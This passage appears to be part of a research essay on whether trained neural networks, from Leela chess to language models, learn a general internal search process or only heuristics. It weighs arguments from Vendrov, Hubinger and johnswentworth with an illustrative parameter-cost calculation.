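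Vendrov describes a network as a fixed amount of computation, with at most 50 steps in sequence and about 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Training adjusts the network's parameters to get the best answers within that limit, so any computation used to weigh up candidates can't be used to improve a direct answer. He thinks training may well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". He makes an exception for tasks such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for a heuristic to exploit.

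Hubinger and colleagues had already accepted part of this, since they expected a penalty on a network's description length to favour search and a penalty on its running time to work against it. The disagreement is therefore largely about which effect is stronger in practice.

In a comment on johnswentworth's essay, Vendrov conceded that general ways of producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect learned search. He said the essay had made him substantially more inclined to expect something like A*, an algorithm that uses estimated distances to decide which routes to explore. But he thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which reuse the same parameters at each step. A commenter on Hubinger's post explains why. In an ordinary network, each pass through a loop needs its own parameters in a later layer, which training has to learn separately. A transformer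 applies the same parameters to every token, but in parallel, so one application cannot use the result of another in the same layer.

Vendrov also uses "search" more narrowly than johnswentworth does. He calls a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before choosing. He estimates that A* typically evaluates millions of candidates on realistic problems, while a person evaluates perhaps a few dozen, so he would call human planning "not very search-like". A network that planned as people do would therefore confirm johnswentworth's prediction without refuting Vendrov's.

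Some researchers go further than Vendrov and argue that networks contain only heuristics. On this view, each layer's heuristics work on the results of earlier layers, and scaling adds more heuristics and combines them in longer chains. Anything that looks like search would also be made of heuristics. This view gives less reason to expect sudden jumps in ability, and would explain why systems can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one.

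This view is hard to test because it can accommodate almost any result. In 2024, researchers argued about it using shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 should have done best with a shift of 13, the most common version, if it relied on familiar cases, and with short shifts if it worked step by step. It did better on short shifts and also had a peak at 13. Critics took the better performance on short shifts as a sign of an algorithm. A defender answered that a heuristic for moving one letter along would give the same result if the model could repeat it only a limited number of times. The view would be easier to test if it limited, for example, how many other heuristics each heuristic can depend on.

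### An illustration of the costs

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these arguments interact. Suppose that separate rules cost h parameters for each task. A shared search costs S parameters once, plus g parameters per task for reading the goal and storing any heuristics specific to it. For n tasks:

separate rules: h × n

shared search: S + g × n

Sharing one search process across n tasks takes less capacity than storing separate rules for each task when n is greater than S / (h − g). Here S is the capacity the search needs, h is the capacity one task's rules need, and g is the capacity needed to connect one task to the search. If h is 20,000, g is 5,000 and S is 1.5 million, sharing takes less capacity above 100 tasks. If connecting a task to the search takes as much capacity as storing rules for it, sharing never takes less.

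If each step of the search fills one layer and needs 150,000 parameters, an ordinary network needs another 150,000 parameters for every additional step. A looped network runs the same layer repeatedly, so it needs only 150,000 however many steps it takes.

| Steps in the search | Layers needed in an ordinary network | Ordinary network: sharing is cheaper above | Looped network: sharing is cheaper above |
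|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 tasks | 10 tasks |
| 20 | 20 | 200 tasks | 10 tasks |
| 40 | 40 | 400 tasks | 10 tasks |

An ordinary network with 32 layers cannot run the 40-step search, no matter how many tasks would benefit from it, but one with 80 layers can.

Extra parameters and extra layers have different effects. For 300 tasks and a ten-step search, separate rules need 6 million parameters and a shared search needs 3 million. A network with 4 million parameters available can handle all the tasks only by sharing. A network with 40 million has room for either solution, and would move towards sharing only if training favoured efficient circuits, as weight decay does. Extra parameters therefore weaken the pressure to compress, much as extra width let networks memorise modular division first. Extra layers make a longer search possible. Larger language models usually have both more width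 and more depth, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

Larger models also learn from more text and pick up rarer skills. With 3,000 tasks, separate rules would need 60 million parameters, more than the larger network has, while a shared search would need 16.5 million. The outcome depends on the number of tasks relative to the network's capacity, and nobody seems to have measured that ratio for a language model.

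Real networks will depart from this arithmetic. Ma and Sojoudi prove that, to write out a depth-first search on densely connected graphs of N points, a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows at least as fast as N², while a two-layer transformer needs only about N log N. For 1,000 points, that is about a million versus 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Assuming one layer per step is also too pessimistic for route-finding. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* cites theoretical work showing that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each layer doubles the reach, six layers cover 40 steps. Chess may not allow this shortcut, because each move changes which moves are possible next.

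The calculation also does not account for whether training can find the more efficient solution. Training improves a network gradually, so it matters how early a partly built solution starts to help. A heuristic helps immediately, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found that adding parameters did not make search easier to learn, which fits this concern.

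### From grokking to a search that accepts any goal

People still extrapolate from small networks to large ones. For example, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, take grokking as a sign that language models shift qualitatively from memorisation to understanding. The prediction of a single general search process goes further and requires four steps to all be right. To illustrate with invented figures, if each step had a 70% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance of all four being right would be 24%.

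The extrapolation first moves from modular addition, which has a closed dataset and an exact rule, to open-ended text, where no exact rule gives the next word. A model might still grok individual language skills that do have exact rules, such as arithmetic. Van Duijn and colleagues themselves caution in a later chapter that models' answers can rely on "patchy heuristics", partly because human text covers the world unevenly and partly because surface statistics are sometimes enough. They also reject the view that models work only at the surface, since some internal representations of the world affect what models write. Both observations fit a mixture of methods better than a general shift to understanding.

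For the trends to point to one general search process, methods for separate tasks would also have to merge. The arithmetic circuits found so far overlap only partly, but that may be because adding three-digit numbers requires no planning, so there is no search to share. The rhyming experiments are a better test. Gemma2 9B uses separate attention heads for rhymes, which counts against a shared planner in that model, though this is only one comparison.

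Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 study that provides some evidence of another kind of shared machinery, an internal workspace in language models called the J-space. Disabling it left fluent writing largely intact but impaired the flexible inference that models use on many complex tasks. A shared place to hold intermediate results would be as useful to many specialised procedures as to a general search, so the finding does not show that there is only one search.

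The third step is from look-ahead to comparing alternatives, and the evidence that Leela compares several lines is weaker than the evidence that it looks ahead. A commenter on Jenner's post argues that a network able to follow one line should be able to follow several in parallel, because networks tend to have spare computing power. The commenter suggests that the hard part is looking further ahead without reusing parameters, and notes that the chess transformers of Ruoss and colleagues seemed to stop improving at about eight layers. The Sokoban networks, which reuse their layers, developed routes that compete with one another. That fits the illustration, in which looping greatly reduces the resources that search needs, although nobody has shown that those networks rank workable routes by how good they are.

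The last step is from search in one domain to a search that accepts any goal. Jenner expects that any search in Leela would be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics. Leela might not even represent the objective of winning. The objective never changed during training, so the network did not need a component in which one objective could be replaced with another. Jenner and colleagues did not look for such a component, but Jenner thinks it "quite unlikely" that Leela has one. Their results would also not distinguish the objective of winning from another objective that usually coincides with it.

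Johnswentworth's argument from subproblems gives a reason to check whether Leela uses one search process for different goals. A chess player might set out to win the queen, then to trap it, then to control its escape squares. If Leela used one process for all of these, researchers might be able to give that process a goal of their own. If they succeeded, that would be strong evidence for his argument, because Leela has had only one final goal.

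Language models are more promising candidates, since their training text contains many different goals and each prompt can set a new one. Under johnswentworth's definition, a model that can plan for a wide range of written problems already does general-purpose search, whether its plans come from one internal process or several. Nathan Helm-Burger, commenting on the essay, suggests testing whether a system can produce new heuristics for a new problem or only reuses a few it already has. He expects the first kind to do much better on unfamiliar tasks. The test would need problems whose useful heuristics do not appear in the training text, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet.

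### Does reasoning in text replace internal search?

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning, and this could push internal search in either direction.

When a model writes out its reasoning, each forward pass has less to do, so some internal search becomes unnecessary. Van Duijn and colleagues report that disabling the J-space hurt performance much less on problems that a model solved with written reasoning. They take this as a sign that the model would otherwise hold that reasoning internally. Outside programs could take over even more of the work. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the more optimisation a built-in procedure does, the less the learned part needs to do.

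Writing also removes two of the obstacles to general search. A model applies the same parameters each time it writes a token, so the text acts as a loop, and a single skill at proposing a step, checking it and backing up can serve any number of steps. Hubinger and colleagues similarly expected the ability to store intermediate results to favour search, because it gives the system more time. In the illustration, writing moves a model from the ordinary column to the looped one, where sharing becomes worthwhile after ten tasks. This favours a general procedure spread over many forward passes, though each pass might contain only heuristics for choosing the next step. Ma and Sojoudi describe the search in trained large models as apparently approximate and driven by heuristics.

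But choosing the next step can itself require search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* points out that a model that must avoid a wrong turn may, in the worst case, have to search all the way to the goal before it writes anything. It also notes that language models have made errors or invented facts after a wrong turn. A model that can recognise a mistake and go back needs less foresight, although each detour uses extra tokens.

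Training on written reasoning could also move search into the forward pass. Leela learned to predict the moves that a full search favoured, and look-ahead developed inside the network. Vendrov expected that AlphaZero's network, which learned in the same way, did not search, though he was less sure about it than about other game-playing systems. Rewarding language models for reaching the right answer in fewer tokens would put similar pressure on them to do internally what they previously wrote out. To measure the effect, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, penalise only one for length, and test both on questions they must answer immediately. If the penalised copy improved more, researchers could look inside it for signs that it compares alternatives, and check whether it uses the same parts for unrelated kinds of problem.
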